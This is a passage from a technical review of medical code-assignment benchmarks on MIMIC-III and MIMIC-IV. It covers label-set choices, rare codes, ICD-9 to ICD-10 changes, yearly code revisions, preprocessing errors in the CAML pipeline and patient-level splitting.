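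The top-50 set also removes most of the hard choices between similar codes. In MIMIC-IV with ICD-10, the 50 codes belong to 38 three-character categories, so most are the only code from their category on the list. The full training set has 25,230 codes in 2,220 categories, or about 11 per category. A system tested on the top 50 mostly has to recognize common conditions, without working out which variant the patient has.

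Excluding notes that have no top-50 code explains only a small part of the size difference between the usual MIMIC-III test sets, which contain 3,372 notes in the full benchmark and 1,729 in the top-50 benchmark. When Kim and colleagues applied this rule to the full benchmark's own split, they lost only 138 test notes. The rest of the difference arises because the CAML researchers used a separate, smaller split for the top 50, whose training set they cut to match the size of one in an earlier study. In MIMIC-IV, the rule removes 483 of 7,851 test notes with ICD-10 codes and 1,304 of 13,709 with ICD-9 codes.

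The lost notes aren't a random sample. Many of those from MIMIC-III are probably about newborns, because V29.0, a code for observing a newborn for suspected infection, appears in 2,529 stays and narrowly misses the list.

### Rare codes

Most codes in these datasets are rare. Nguyen and colleagues found that half of the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV appear on at most three discharge summaries. Of the 26,096 codes, 18,483 have ten examples or fewer, and only 626 have more than 500. The ICD-9 part has more notes and fewer codes, so its codes are typically less rare, with half appearing on at most twelve summaries.

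Nguyen and colleagues report that 6.3% of ICD-10 codes occur only in the test notes. They don't say which total this is a percentage of, but it must be the 9,159 codes in the test set, which gives about 580 codes. If it were all 26,096 codes, the result would be more than 1,600, and only 866 codes are missing from the training notes. An ordinary fixed-label classifier can't learn these 580 codes. They barely affect micro-F1, since even with two occurrences each they would make up less than 1% of the code assignments in the test set. They affect macro-F1 much more.

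Removing codes with fewer than ten examples is a reasonable response to this problem. About 16% of the notes in the benchmark by Edin and colleagues are in the test set, so a code with nine examples has one or two there on average. A single decision can change that code's F1 from 0 to 1, and an average that includes thousands of such scores is very noisy. The filter removes about 70% of the ICD-10 codes but only about 2% of their occurrences, lowering the average from 16.0 to 15.7 codes per note.

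That average understates the loss for some patients. In MIMIC-IV with ICD-10, about one in four notes (30,332 of 122,278) has at least one code that the filter removes. In MIMIC-III, it's one in five. A filtered benchmark can't show whether a model misses these codes, which matters if a hospital wants to find patients with an unusual disease or if a missing rare code changes the payment for a stay.

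The filter also has a large effect on macro-F1. Liu and Nguyen trained DualLAAT, a classifier that derives its code vectors from written descriptions, on all codes and scored it on both label sets. On MIMIC-IV with ICD-10, its micro-F1 was 0.580 on the filtered codes and 0.571 on the full set, while its macro-F1 fell from 0.299 to 0.112. The macro-F1 scores imply a mean F1 of about 0.03 on the 18,143 rare codes that the filter removes.

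Readers who overlook the label set can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from macro-F1. The best MIMIC-IV result in *Beyond ICD Codes* comes from a four-billion-parameter language model trained to write each code as a short series of tokens, with related codes sharing their first tokens. It has a micro-F1 of 0.595 and a macro-F1 of 0.122. The model looks very poor at rare codes when its macro-F1 is compared with DualLAAT's 0.299 on the filtered codes, but about equal to DualLAAT when compared with its 0.112 on the full set. The full-set comparison is much fairer, though still imperfect because the language model's label set leaves out procedures.

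PLM-ICD has the same problem. Its macro-F1 on MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 is 0.211 in the benchmark by Edin and colleagues and 0.049 in the one by Nguyen and colleagues. The two benchmarks use different splits, but rare codes probably account for most of the gap.

### Models that change places

Several studies scored the same models on both the full label set and the top 50, and some pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the two sets. The shorter set would do little harm if it raised every model's score without changing the ranking, but these reversals mean that a model that does better on the top 50 may do worse on the full set.

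The table shows micro-F1 for these pairs. CNN is a plain convolutional network without CAML's label-wise attention. MSMN matches notes against several synonyms for each code. The last row comes from *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?*, in which Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen (2021) put seven pretrained encoders into the same network. These include BioBERT and PubMedBERT, both trained on biomedical articles.

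| Models compared | Source and data | Full set | Top 50 | Training notes for top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN / CAML | CAML paper, MIMIC-III | 0.419 / **0.539** | **0.625** / 0.614 | 8,067 |
| CNN / CAML | Kim and colleagues, original MIMIC-III sets | 0.419 / **0.502** | **0.652** / 0.593 | 8,066 |
| CNN / CAML | Kim and colleagues, corrected MIMIC-III sets | 0.420 / **0.506** | **0.693** / 0.690 | 44,728 |
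| MSMN / PLM-ICD | Nguyen and colleagues, MIMIC-IV ICD-9 | 0.612 / **0.625** | **0.758** / 0.755 | 170,664 |
| MSMN / PLM-ICD | Nguyen and colleagues, MIMIC-IV ICD-10 | 0.559 / **0.570** | **0.742** / 0.733 | 104,077 |
| BioBERT / PubMedBERT | Ji and colleagues, MIMIC-III | **0.470** / 0.445 | 0.660 / **0.681** | 8,066 |

In the CAML paper, CAML beats the CNN by 0.12 F1 on the full label set but loses to it by about 0.01 on the top 50. The two tests also differed in training data, as the top-50 training set was about a sixth the size of the full one. The researchers had tuned CAML's main settings on the full set and reused them for the top 50. They suspected that these settings suited larger datasets and expected CAML to improve if tuned for the top 50.

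Kim and colleagues' results help separate these causes. On the original top-50 data, the CNN beat CAML by almost six points. They then used the full benchmark's split for the top 50, which gave more than five times as many training notes, and corrected two wrong entries that processing errors had put in the code list. The CNN's lead shrank to 0.3 points, within the variation between runs, and CAML moved slightly ahead on precision among the five highest-scored codes. Most of the CNN's advantage therefore seems to have come from the small training set.

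Even with plenty of training data, CAML only matches the CNN on the top 50 codes, though it leads by almost nine points on the full set. The CNN probably trails there because it summarizes each note in a single vector, a design that also did much worse on the full set when Huang and colleagues tried it. Top-50 results therefore don't show most of the benefit of label-wise attention.

On MIMIC-IV, PLM-ICD scores higher than MSMN on the full label set but lower on the top 50, in both code editions. A small training set can't explain this reversal, because the top-50 versions keep more than 90% of the training notes. The gaps are small, at 0.3 to 1.3 points, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so the evidence for any one gap is weak.

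On ICD-9, PLM-ICD scored about one point higher than MSMN on codes with more than 500 examples when both models were trained on all the codes. MSMN scored higher only when both were trained on the top 50 alone. This suggests that MSMN isn't simply better at frequent codes, and that a model built for 50 codes may behave differently from one built for 11,000, even on the common codes.

An encoder chosen for its top-50 score could also do worse than others on the full set. PubMedBERT was the best of the seven encoders on the top 50 but came fourth on the full set, 2.5 points behind BioBERT. The general-purpose BERT was last on the top 50 by 14 points but beat two of the medical encoders on the full set.

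Gan and colleagues point to a further case, the six models that Edin and colleagues retrained. They rank them by macro AUC, which measures how reliably a model scores notes that have a code above notes that don't, averaged over codes. From worst to best, the orders are:

- **Top 50:** Bi-GRU, CAML, CNN, MultiResCNN, LAAT, PLM-ICD
- **Full set:** CNN, Bi-GRU, CAML, LAAT, MultiResCNN, PLM-ICD

Gan and colleagues describe the correlation between top-50 and full rankings as low, which seems too strong for these six models. The rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. PLM-ICD comes first in both rankings and the same three models fill the bottom half, so the order changes only within each half.

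The results of Kim and colleagues are more mixed. By micro-F1, the rank correlation between the top-50 and full label sets is also 0.77 for their six models, and the same three models lead on both. By macro AUC, the correlation is only 0.37, mainly because DCAN ranks first on the top 50 and fifth on the full set. DCAN's developers had published settings only for the top 50, and Kim and colleagues reused them for the full set, so poor tuning may explain part of DCAN's fall in rank.

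The top-50 label set can usually separate a strong group of models from a weak one, but it's unreliable for ranking models that score within a few points of each other. Most claims of progress in this field are about differences of that size.

### The case for a short list

Many researchers have made such claims on the top 50 anyway. Gan and colleagues sorted 25 studies by the results they reported:

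| Results reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Top 50 only | 8 |
| Other short lists, without the full set | 3 |
| Top 50 and full set, with the top 50 used to emphasize the contribution | 4 |
| Top 50 and full set, without that emphasis | 8 |
| Full set only | 2 |

By this count, 12 of the 25 relied on the top 50 as their only result or main selling point. Another three used only short lists. Gan and colleagues picked the studies to show that the practice is common, not through a systematic review, so 12 in 25 isn't an estimate for the whole field. *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) puts top-50 and top-100 studies in the same table, so readers can easily end up comparing scores from different tasks.

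One sensible reason to use a short code list is that training on MIMIC-III then takes much less computing, so a small laboratory can try many designs. This reduction comes from the smaller training set, which has about 8,000 notes instead of 48,000, and a team could get much of it by sampling notes and keeping all the codes. On MIMIC-IV with ICD-10, the top-50 version still has 104,077 training notes, compared with 110,442 for the full set, and the encoder has to read all of them. The shorter list reduces per-code computation but hardly shrinks the model. In tests by Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen, a network for long notes had 115 million parameters for the top 50 and 128 million for the full set.

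Another reason is that a short list fits in a prompt. The earlier estimate by Motzfeldt and colleagues, of more than a million tokens for all of ICD-10-CM, works out at roughly 14 tokens per code. At that rate, 50 codes take about 700 tokens, and the 7,942 codes of the filtered MIMIC-IV set take about 110,000. The longer list is expensive to send with every note, but many current models accept prompts of that length. Prompt length is therefore a good reason to limit the list when a model can't search for codes, but the limit doesn't have to be as low as 50.

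The best argument for the top-50 set is that its codes have enough examples for a model to learn them. Motzfeldt and colleagues, citing Edin and colleagues, report that a code's F1 rises with its frequency until it has roughly 100 training examples and then levels off. The standard top-50 training set for MIMIC-III has about 920 examples per code on average. Results on these codes therefore reflect how well a model reads notes, with little effect from a shortage of data, which makes the set useful for checking whether a new design works at all.

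But the same finding supports a much longer list. In MIMIC-IV with ICD-10, 1,963 codes have more than 100 examples, almost 40 times as many codes as in the top 50. The ten-example filter is too loose to ensure enough training data, since about three-quarters of the codes it keeps have 100 examples or fewer. A cut-off near 100 would keep the codes that a classifier has a fair chance of learning, and researchers could report results for the rarer codes separately, as Liu and Nguyen do.

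## Code editions: ICD-9, ICD-10 and yearly revisions

Two benchmarks can use the same frequency cut-off and still include different codes, because the official code list changes over time. US hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM and ICD-10-PCS on October 1, 2015. MIMIC-III ends before that date and MIMIC-IV spans it, so only MIMIC-IV has codes from both editions. Smaller yearly revisions also affect scores.

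### What changed in ICD-10

ICD-9-CM has about 14,500 diagnosis codes of three to five characters, and ICD-10-CM has about 70,000 codes of up to seven. These figures come from *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), a user's guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The longer codes add detail, such as the exact body part and the type of encounter, and do so more consistently. For example, ICD-9-CM has separate codes for stress fractures of the lower leg, foot, thigh and pelvis but puts every other bone under 733.95, while ICD-10-CM has a code for each likely site.

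Procedure codes changed even more. Keyhole removal of the appendix is 47.01 in ICD-9-CM and 0DTJ4ZZ in ICD-10-PCS, where each character has its own meaning. The first five stand for surgery (0), the digestive system (D), removal of a whole body part (T), the appendix (J) and the keyhole approach (4). The two Zs mean that the surgeon left no device in place and that no further detail applies.

### Why the mapping tables give no single answer

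The government publishes tables, called General Equivalence Mappings, that link the two editions in both directions. Procedures have their own pair of tables, which CMS's *Procedure Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2017) explains. CDC warns users not to treat the diagnosis tables as a simple crosswalk, since most of the matches are approximate. Its guide includes these examples:

| Relation | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM |
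|---|---|---|
| One code to one | 003.21, salmonella meningitis | A02.21 |
| One code to a choice of three | 599.72, microscopic blood in the urine | R31.1, R31.21 or R31.29 |
| Seven codes to one | 010.90 to 010.96, primary tuberculosis by method of detection | A15.7 |
| Two codes together to one | 995.92, severe sepsis, with 785.52, septic shock | R65.21 |
| Different basis of classification | 649.50, 649.51 and 649.53, spotting in pregnancy by episode of care | O26.851 to O26.859, by trimester |

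A program that converts the ICD-9-CM code 599.72 to ICD-10-CM has to pick one of three codes, and the right choice depends on information in the patient's record that the old code doesn't contain. Liu and Nguyen, citing earlier research, report that only 24.3% of ICD-9-CM codes have an exact match in ICD-10-CM.

In the sepsis example, the same reading of a note can also earn different scores under the two editions. Suppose a system recognizes severe sepsis but misses the septic shock. Under ICD-9-CM, it outputs 995.92 and omits 785.52, which gives one true positive, one false negative and an F1 of 0.67 on these codes. Under ICD-10-CM, it outputs R65.20 (severe sepsis without shock) when the reference code is R65.21, which gives one false positive, one false negative and an F1 of zero.

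### PLM-ICD on both editions

*Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* reports the best-known scores for one model on both editions, using its own filtered label sets. On MIMIC-IV, PLM-ICD had a micro-F1 of 0.626 and a macro-F1 of 0.298 with ICD-9 codes, but 0.585 and 0.211 with ICD-10 codes. The table also gives PLM-ICD's MIMIC-III scores and the dataset sizes that Liu and Nguyen report. The examples per code are calculated from the three columns before them.

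| Dataset | Notes | Codes | Codes per note | Examples per code | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, ICD-9 | 52,712 | 3,681 | 15.6 | 223 | 0.596 | 0.266 |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 | 209,326 | 6,150 | 13.3 | 453 | 0.626 | 0.298 |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 | 122,278 | 7,942 | 15.7 | 242 | 0.585 | 0.211 |

Models score four points lower in micro-F1 on the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV than on the ICD-9 part, but this gap can't be attributed to the edition alone because the two parts differ in other ways. The ICD-9 part has 71% more notes and fewer codes, so a classifier trains on almost twice as many examples of each code. The ICD-9 notes date from 2008 to 2015 and the ICD-10 notes from 2015 to 2019, and treatments and writing habits may have changed in between. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, the later notes are also longer, averaging 1,662 words compared with 1,460.

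The MIMIC-III row suggests that these other differences matter a lot. Micro-F1 differs by three points between the two ICD-9 rows, even though the edition is the same. MIMIC-III has about as many examples per code as the ICD-10 data, and PLM-ICD's micro-F1 is only 1.1 points higher on MIMIC-III. The macro-F1 gap is still 5.5 points, so finer codes may well make the task harder for uncommon conditions. But MIMIC-III covers only critical care, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edition either. A better test would train on equal numbers of notes from each edition, or have coders code the same notes in both.

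MultiResCNN, a convolutional model, also scores lower on ICD-10 than on ICD-9 in the same benchmark, dropping from 0.604 to 0.569 according to two HyperAI leaderboards, *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9* and its ICD-10 counterpart. All five models that Nguyen and colleagues tested on the full label sets lose between 4 and 6 points of micro-F1 from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

In those tests, micro-F1 scores differ between ICD-9 and ICD-10, but the five models rank in the same order on both, with PLM-ICD first and CAML last. By macro-F1, PLM-ICD leads on ICD-9 with 0.144 but comes third on ICD-10 with 0.049, behind JointLAAT (0.057) and MSMN (0.054). JointLAAT first predicts broad categories and MSMN uses synonyms for codes, so both have some information about a code besides its training examples. That could help when examples are scarce, but the ICD-10 gaps are under one point.

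### Yearly revisions

A new ICD-10-CM list takes effect every October 1, and in some years there are further changes in April. The discharge date determines which list applies. The fiscal year 2022 codes cover discharges from October 1, 2021 through September 30, 2022, according to the Indiana State Medical Association's notice *ICD-10-CM codes now available for FY 2022*. That revision added 159 codes, according to ICD10monitor's *FY 2022 ICD-10-CM Codes Now Available* (2021). This is about 0.2% of the list, but a revision can affect very common conditions.

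The code for an unspecified depressive disorder changed from F32.9 to F32.A on October 1, 2021, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *2021 DSM-5 Diagnoses and New ICD-10-CM Codes* (2021). The title of F32.9 is "Major depressive disorder, single episode, unspecified", so under the old rule coders recorded plain "depression" as a more specific illness. About 30% of patients report symptoms of depression to their primary care providers, but fewer than 10% of these patients have major depression, according to *Depression Not Otherwise Specified* (2021) in the American Hospital Association's journal *AHA Coding Clinic*.

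The 2022 edition of ICD-10-CM added F32.A for unspecified depression. F32.9 remains valid for major depression, according to the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's *New/Updated ICD-10-CM Diagnosis Codes for 2022*. A program that only checks whether a code exists will therefore accept either code, even when it doesn't match the diagnosis.

Nguyen and colleagues print part of a MIMIC-IV note about a patient whose stomach infection kept her from taking her hydrocortisone, which led to an adrenal crisis. The reference codes are A08.4 (viral intestinal infection), E27.1 (adrenal insufficiency), E86.0 (dehydration), E03.9 (hypothyroidism) and F32.9. Suppose the full note says only "depression", and an agent looks the word up in the current index. It finds F32.A. If its other four codes are right, it has four true positives, one false positive and one false negative:

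$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4}{2 \times 4 + 1 + 1} = 0.80$$

The agent loses a fifth of the score even though it followed today's rules. If the researchers remove codes that never occur in MIMIC-IV from the agent's output, F32.A drops out and F1 rises to 0.89, but F32.9 is still missing. A classifier trained on MIMIC-IV avoids the problem because it learned F32.9 from notes of the same period. On a note from 2025, the agent would have the advantage because the classifier can't output F32.A.

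A revision can also fall within the years that a dataset covers. Through September 2017, A04.7 was the code for a bowel infection with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. CMS's *ICD-10-CM Tabular List of Diseases and Injuries 2018 Addenda* (2018) splits it into A04.71 for recurrent infections and A04.72 for all others. In MIMIC-IV, a first infection should therefore have the code A04.7 in an older note and A04.72 in a newer one. A classifier treats these as unrelated codes and cannot reliably predict which one the coder used unless the note contains some other clue to the year.

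Sometimes only the index changes. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Index to Diseases and Injuries 2021 Addenda* (2021) moves the entry for an abdominal abscess after a procedure from T81.49 to T81.43. An agent that searches the index would change its answer that year, even if its code list already included both codes.

### What MIMIC-IV's dates reveal

Matching each note to its code edition would solve much of this, but MIMIC-IV doesn't give the exact year. To protect privacy, its curators shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which puts the stays in the 22nd century. The intervals between a patient's stays remain correct. For each patient, the database also links one shifted year, called the anchor year, to a range of three real years.

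Suppose a patient's anchor year is 2150 and the range is 2014 to 2016. A stay in 2152 took place about two years later, between about 2016 and 2018. Those years include parts of four fiscal years, so any of four yearly editions could apply. The codes sometimes narrow this down. If the stay has the code A04.72, the discharge came after September 2017, which leaves only the 2018 and 2019 editions.

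The database also labels each code as ICD-9 or ICD-10, so a researcher can always tell whether a stay came before or after October 2015. Within the ICD-10 years, however, many notes can't be matched to a single edition. Even so, none of the notes should have F32.A, because they end in 2019, before that code was introduced.

### The same notes under 2025 rules

Recoding old notes under new rules avoids comparing different patients. Gan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for the MDACE charts in *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge*. Cheng and colleagues had named changing guidelines as one likely reason the MDACE coders disagreed with the hospital's coders.

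For the new version, MDACE-2025, one expert coded the charts under the 2025 rules, put the codes in order and added comments on difficult decisions. The shared test set has 61 stays with 116 notes:

| Test set | Distinct diagnosis codes | Distinct procedure codes | Codes per stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDACE | 320 | 43 | 11.11 |
| MDACE-2025 | 451 | 16 | 14.84 |

The total rose by about a third, from about 678 codes to about 905. Gan and colleagues report agreement between the versions rather than a count of changed codes. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.67 for diagnoses and 0.41 for procedures.

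The two versions differ in the annotator's thoroughness as well as in the code edition, so the new rules explain only part of the change. The expert added many codes for symptoms, medical history and allergies, and kept procedure codes only where an operative note supported them. Another coder working under the 2025 rules might have added fewer codes.

Gan and colleagues also built RAG-Coding, a language-model system that consults the official list and guidelines. Despite the label "agentic" in the paper, it is a workflow with four steps:

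1. The model proposes codes and quotes the evidence for each. Its prompt includes the two most similar notes from the MDACE training data, with their codes.
2. A program retrieves the entries for these codes from a graph of the Tabular List, which records each code's description, its place in the hierarchy and its links to other codes, such as "code first" notes. The model uses them to remove wrong codes.
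3. The model summarizes the guidelines that apply to each remaining code. The system stores the summaries for reuse.
4. The model checks each code against its summary and keeps, removes or replaces it. In one case it replaced I10, for hypertension, with I12.9, because the patient also had chronic kidney disease.

GPT-4.1's micro-F1 on the original MDACE was 0.41 after the first step, 0.47 after the second and 0.51 after the fourth. When the model instead reviewed its first answer from memory, the score stayed at 0.41, so the improvement came from the reference material.

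A developer can move to a new edition by replacing the graph and the summaries, without retraining the model. For MDACE, the researchers used the April 2022 code list and guidelines, because the original 2021 guidelines had an incomplete table of contents. The 2022 list already includes F32.A, so even this test may mix editions slightly. For MDACE-2025, they used the April 2025 versions.

The table gives diagnosis scores for every system on both versions. MedCodER combines codes generated by a model with codes found by search, and Tree Search works down the code hierarchy level by level. PLM-ICD could output any of about 16,000 codes, and the other systems any of about 70,000.

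| System | MDACE, micro-F1 | MDACE, macro-F1 | MDACE-2025, micro-F1 | MDACE-2025, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Tree Search, GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| MedCodER, GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Code Like Humans, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
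| RAG-Coding, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| RAG-Coding, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| RAG-Coding, Qwen3 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

With GPT-5, RAG-Coding scores about the same as PLM-ICD on the old codes and eight points higher on the new ones. Gan and colleagues conclude that RAG-Coding generalizes well to updated guidelines and attribute PLM-ICD's drop partly to its older training data.

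This is less convincing given the other rows, where RAG-Coding loses four to seven points with each of the other four language models, much like PLM-ICD, although it had the 2025 list and guidelines. With GPT-4.1, it ends up scoring below PLM-ICD. So access to the current edition was not enough to prevent a drop in score. The new reference codes include many more symptom codes, and RAG-Coding's second step often removes these as redundant, which may have lowered recall.

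Most of PLM-ICD's drop seems to come from a longer list of expected codes, and outdated codes can't be the main reason here either. The notes are the same, so the trained model presumably gave the same output both times. Its precision rose from 0.54 to 0.62, so about 15% more of its codes matched the new reference. But recall fell from 0.53 to 0.39 because the expert had added so many codes. A lower decision threshold might reverse some of the drop.

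### Training on both editions

Old notes can still help a model learn a new edition. Liu and Nguyen trained one model, DualLAAT, on ICD-9 and ICD-10 notes together. PLM-ICD can't easily do this, because nothing in its matrix $\mathbf{W}$ links an ICD-9 code to its ICD-10 relatives. DualLAAT instead computes each row of $\mathbf{W}$ from the code's description:

$$\mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}(\tanh(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{U})\,\mathbf{Z})$$

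$\mathbf{Z}$ represents the note, as in PLM-ICD. Each row of $\mathbf{C}$ is a text encoder's vector for one code description, and $\mathbf{U}$ is a matrix of learned weights. Codes with similar descriptions get similar rows, even if they belong to different editions. During training, each batch of notes uses a single edition, and the model scores 8,192 codes at a time, the batch's reference codes plus a random sample of others.

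The ICD-9 data added roughly 193,000 training notes to the 89,000 with ICD-10 codes. On the 18,143 ICD-10 codes with fewer than ten examples, micro-F1 rose from 0.084 to 0.107, a 27% relative gain. On the more frequent ICD-10 codes, the stronger version of the model improved from 0.575 to 0.580 in micro-F1 and from 0.279 to 0.299 in macro-F1.

PLM-ICD's macro-F1 on those frequent codes is 0.211, so DualLAAT was already well ahead before ICD-9 notes were added to its training data. Most of its lead must come from the model and its training, and about two points from the older data. A micro-F1 of 0.107 on rare codes is far too low for practical use.

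Rare ICD-9 codes improved more, from 0.072 to 0.109, but this result is less reliable because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap in time and use different patient identifiers, so some test patients may also be in the training data. The risk is negligible for ICD-10, since Liu and Nguyen found only one test patient who also had ICD-9 records in MIMIC-IV.

Since so few codes match exactly, Liu and Nguyen suggest that the model benefits from medical meaning the two editions share. This is plausible, but tripling the number of notes could also have helped by teaching the model to read the hospital's discharge summaries better. Training on the same ICD-9 notes with their codes shuffled would help separate the two explanations.

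The design could also help with yearly revisions, because a developer can change the list of descriptions without retraining. The model could score F32.A from the words "Depression, unspecified" before any training note contained the code. Liu and Nguyen tested the model only on MIMIC, whose notes end two years before that code took effect.

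## From hospital database to training and test sets

Two teams can agree on a label set and a code edition and still build different benchmarks from the same database. MIMIC doesn't come as a list of notes with their codes. The notes are in one table, the diagnosis codes in another and the procedure codes in a third, and an admission number links them. Each team writes or borrows a program that does roughly the following:

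1. It selects the discharge summaries and attaches any later addenda.
2. It collects the codes with the same admission number and drops stays that have none.
3. It counts the codes and picks the label set.
4. It cleans the text.
5. It assigns each stay to the training, validation or test set.

The first two steps already remove many admissions. MIMIC-IV covers 431,231 admissions of 180,733 patients, but Nguyen and colleagues could use only 331,669 admissions of 145,855 patients. Khaled, Sabir and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* that few benchmark studies on MIMIC-IV use uniform preprocessing, consistent splits and shared metrics. Their review covers medical prediction in general, but medical coding has a well-documented example of the problems this inconsistency causes.

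### Lost zeros and repeated codes

Most papers on MIMIC-III use the program that the CAML researchers released in 2018 and inherit its errors. Kim and colleagues documented two of these errors when they released AnEMIC ("An Error-reduced MIMIC ICD Coding benchmark"), a corrected set of programs.

The first error removed zeros from some codes. MIMIC-III stores ICD-9 codes without the point, so 401.9 appears as 4019. The CAML program didn't specify that the codes were text, so the software read some of them as numbers and dropped their leading zeros, turning 0040 into 40. This could affect more than 190 of the 8,930 codes. The program then put the points back, saved the codes to a file and read them as numbers again, which also removed trailing zeros. For example, 93.90, the code for breathing support through a mask, became 93.9. The full label set had 8,922 codes instead of 8,930, presumably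 because some codes became identical without their zeros.

The second error is that the CAML program ranked codes by frequency using every entry for a code, even when the database listed it several times for one stay. The code 33.24, for taking a sample from the airways through a viewing tube, appears 11 times in a single stay. It has 3,188 entries but applies to only 2,607 stays. Repeats are common for procedures, which a patient can have more than once, and rare for diagnoses. The code for high blood pressure, 401.9, has only seven extra entries out of about 20,000.

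Together, the two errors put 33.24 and 45.13 on the top-50 list in place of 93.90 and V45.82. The developers of TransICD, a later classifier, fixed the zeros but still counted the repeats, which produced a third list:

| Code | Meaning | Stays | CAML list | TransICD list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.90 | Breathing support through a mask | 2,656 | No | Yes | Yes |
| V45.82 | Earlier angioplasty of a heart artery | 2,651 | No | No | Yes |
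| 37.23 | Catheterization of both sides of the heart | 2,619 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 33.24 | Sample from the airways | 2,607 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45.13 | Endoscopy of the small intestine | 2,552 | Yes | Yes | No |

A paper that reports results on "MIMIC-III top-50" may therefore have used any of three code lists. Kim and colleagues included settings that reproduce both errors, so researchers can compare new models with those in old papers. A year after the correction, Nguyen and colleagues still gave the old count of 8,922 codes for MIMIC-III.

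Kim and colleagues trained six models on both the original and the corrected datasets, three times each. The table shows average micro-F1:

| Model | Top 50, original | Top 50, corrected | Full set, original | Full set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| CAML | 0.593 | 0.690 | 0.502 | 0.506 |
| MultiResCNN | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.551 | 0.555 |
| DCAN | 0.690 | 0.724 | 0.527 | 0.533 |
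| TransICD | 0.637 | 0.679 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
| Fusion | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.555 | 0.560 |

On the top 50 codes, every model gained at least three points and CAML gained almost ten. But these gains can't be attributed to the corrected codes alone, because the corrected version also has a larger training set (44,728 notes instead of 8,066) and different test notes.

The full-set columns show the effect of the label errors more clearly, because the notes in each part stayed the same and only the codes changed. No model's score moved by more than 0.006, which is about the variation between runs. The errors could matter more on a list of 50 codes, but the two restored codes make up only about 2% of the code assignments in the corrected top-50 data. Even a model that always missed the two wrong codes and always found their replacements would gain less than two points of micro-F1.

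Most of CAML's gain must therefore come from the larger training set or the different test notes. A much bigger study, *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026), supports the first explanation. It trained the same classifier on increasing amounts of Danish hospital records and always tested it on the same patients. Micro-F1 rose from 0.617 with 100,000 training patients to 0.690 with 500,000, and from 0.658 with 200,000 to 0.701 with a million. A fivefold increase in data thus added four to seven points, with no change to the codes.

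Even with the same notes and codes, a second team may get a different score. On the original full dataset, Kim and colleagues measured 0.502 for CAML, while the 2018 paper reports 0.539. One difference is that the CAML researchers trained their word vectors on all discharge summaries, including the test notes, while Kim and colleagues used only the training notes. Including the test notes is a mild form of leakage, since the vectors contain no information about the test codes. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the CNN started from the same kind of vectors and scored 0.419 in both studies.

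### Lowercasing, punctuation and length

The CAML program also established a common way of cleaning the text, described in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. The program converts everything to lowercase and deletes every token without a letter, so it removes "500" but keeps "250mg". It replaces words found in fewer than three training notes with a placeholder and cuts each note after 2,500 tokens. This leaves a vocabulary of 51,917 words, a manageable number for a model that must learn word meanings from hospital notes alone.

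The cleaning also removes medical information. One passage in the CAML paper reads "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". The missing number is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, which doctors use to judge heart function. The adrenal crisis note printed by Nguyen and colleagues has hydrocortisone in "mg" but no dose.

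AnEMIC also has an option to delete very common words. Its list adds "history" to a standard English list that already contains "no" and "not". With this option on, "no history of stroke" becomes "stroke", which loses the negation needed to decide whether to code a stroke.

Punctuation probably matters more to a language model than to the older classifiers. CAML learned its word vectors from stripped text, so it never depended on commas or headings. A language model has learned from ordinary documents, where line breaks separate items, colons follow headings and question marks express doubt. If a doctor writes "?pneumonia" and the program deletes the question mark, a suspected diagnosis looks confirmed. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* keeps punctuation and document structure for its language models because they are useful. Running one model on both versions of the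 same notes would test this directly. Without such a test, comparing a language model that reads the original text with a classifier that reads stripped text can't separate the effect of the cleaning from that of the model.

The length limit has mattered less. Gan and colleagues cite a finding from the 2023 benchmark that cutting notes after 2,500 words instead of 4,000 made little difference. The average MIMIC-III note has about 1,500 words, so most notes are probably under both limits. In a very long note, though, the cut may remove the discharge diagnosis, which usually comes near the end. The finding doesn't apply to whole charts, since an inpatient chart in MDACE averages more than 19,000 tokens and a 2,500-word limit would remove most of it.

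### Splitting by patient, by code and by time

The final step divides the notes into training and test sets. The simplest method assigns stays at random, but patients often come back, so the same patient can appear in both sets. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, 65,675 patients account for 122,304 MIMIC-IV notes, or almost two each. *Representation Before Training* (2026), a study of models that predict medical events, kept each patient's stays together when it divided MIMIC-IV. In its test set, 75.1% of stays came from patients with at least two stays there. Assigning such stays at random instead, with 90% for training, would leave at least about two-thirds of the test stays with another stay by the same patient in the training set.

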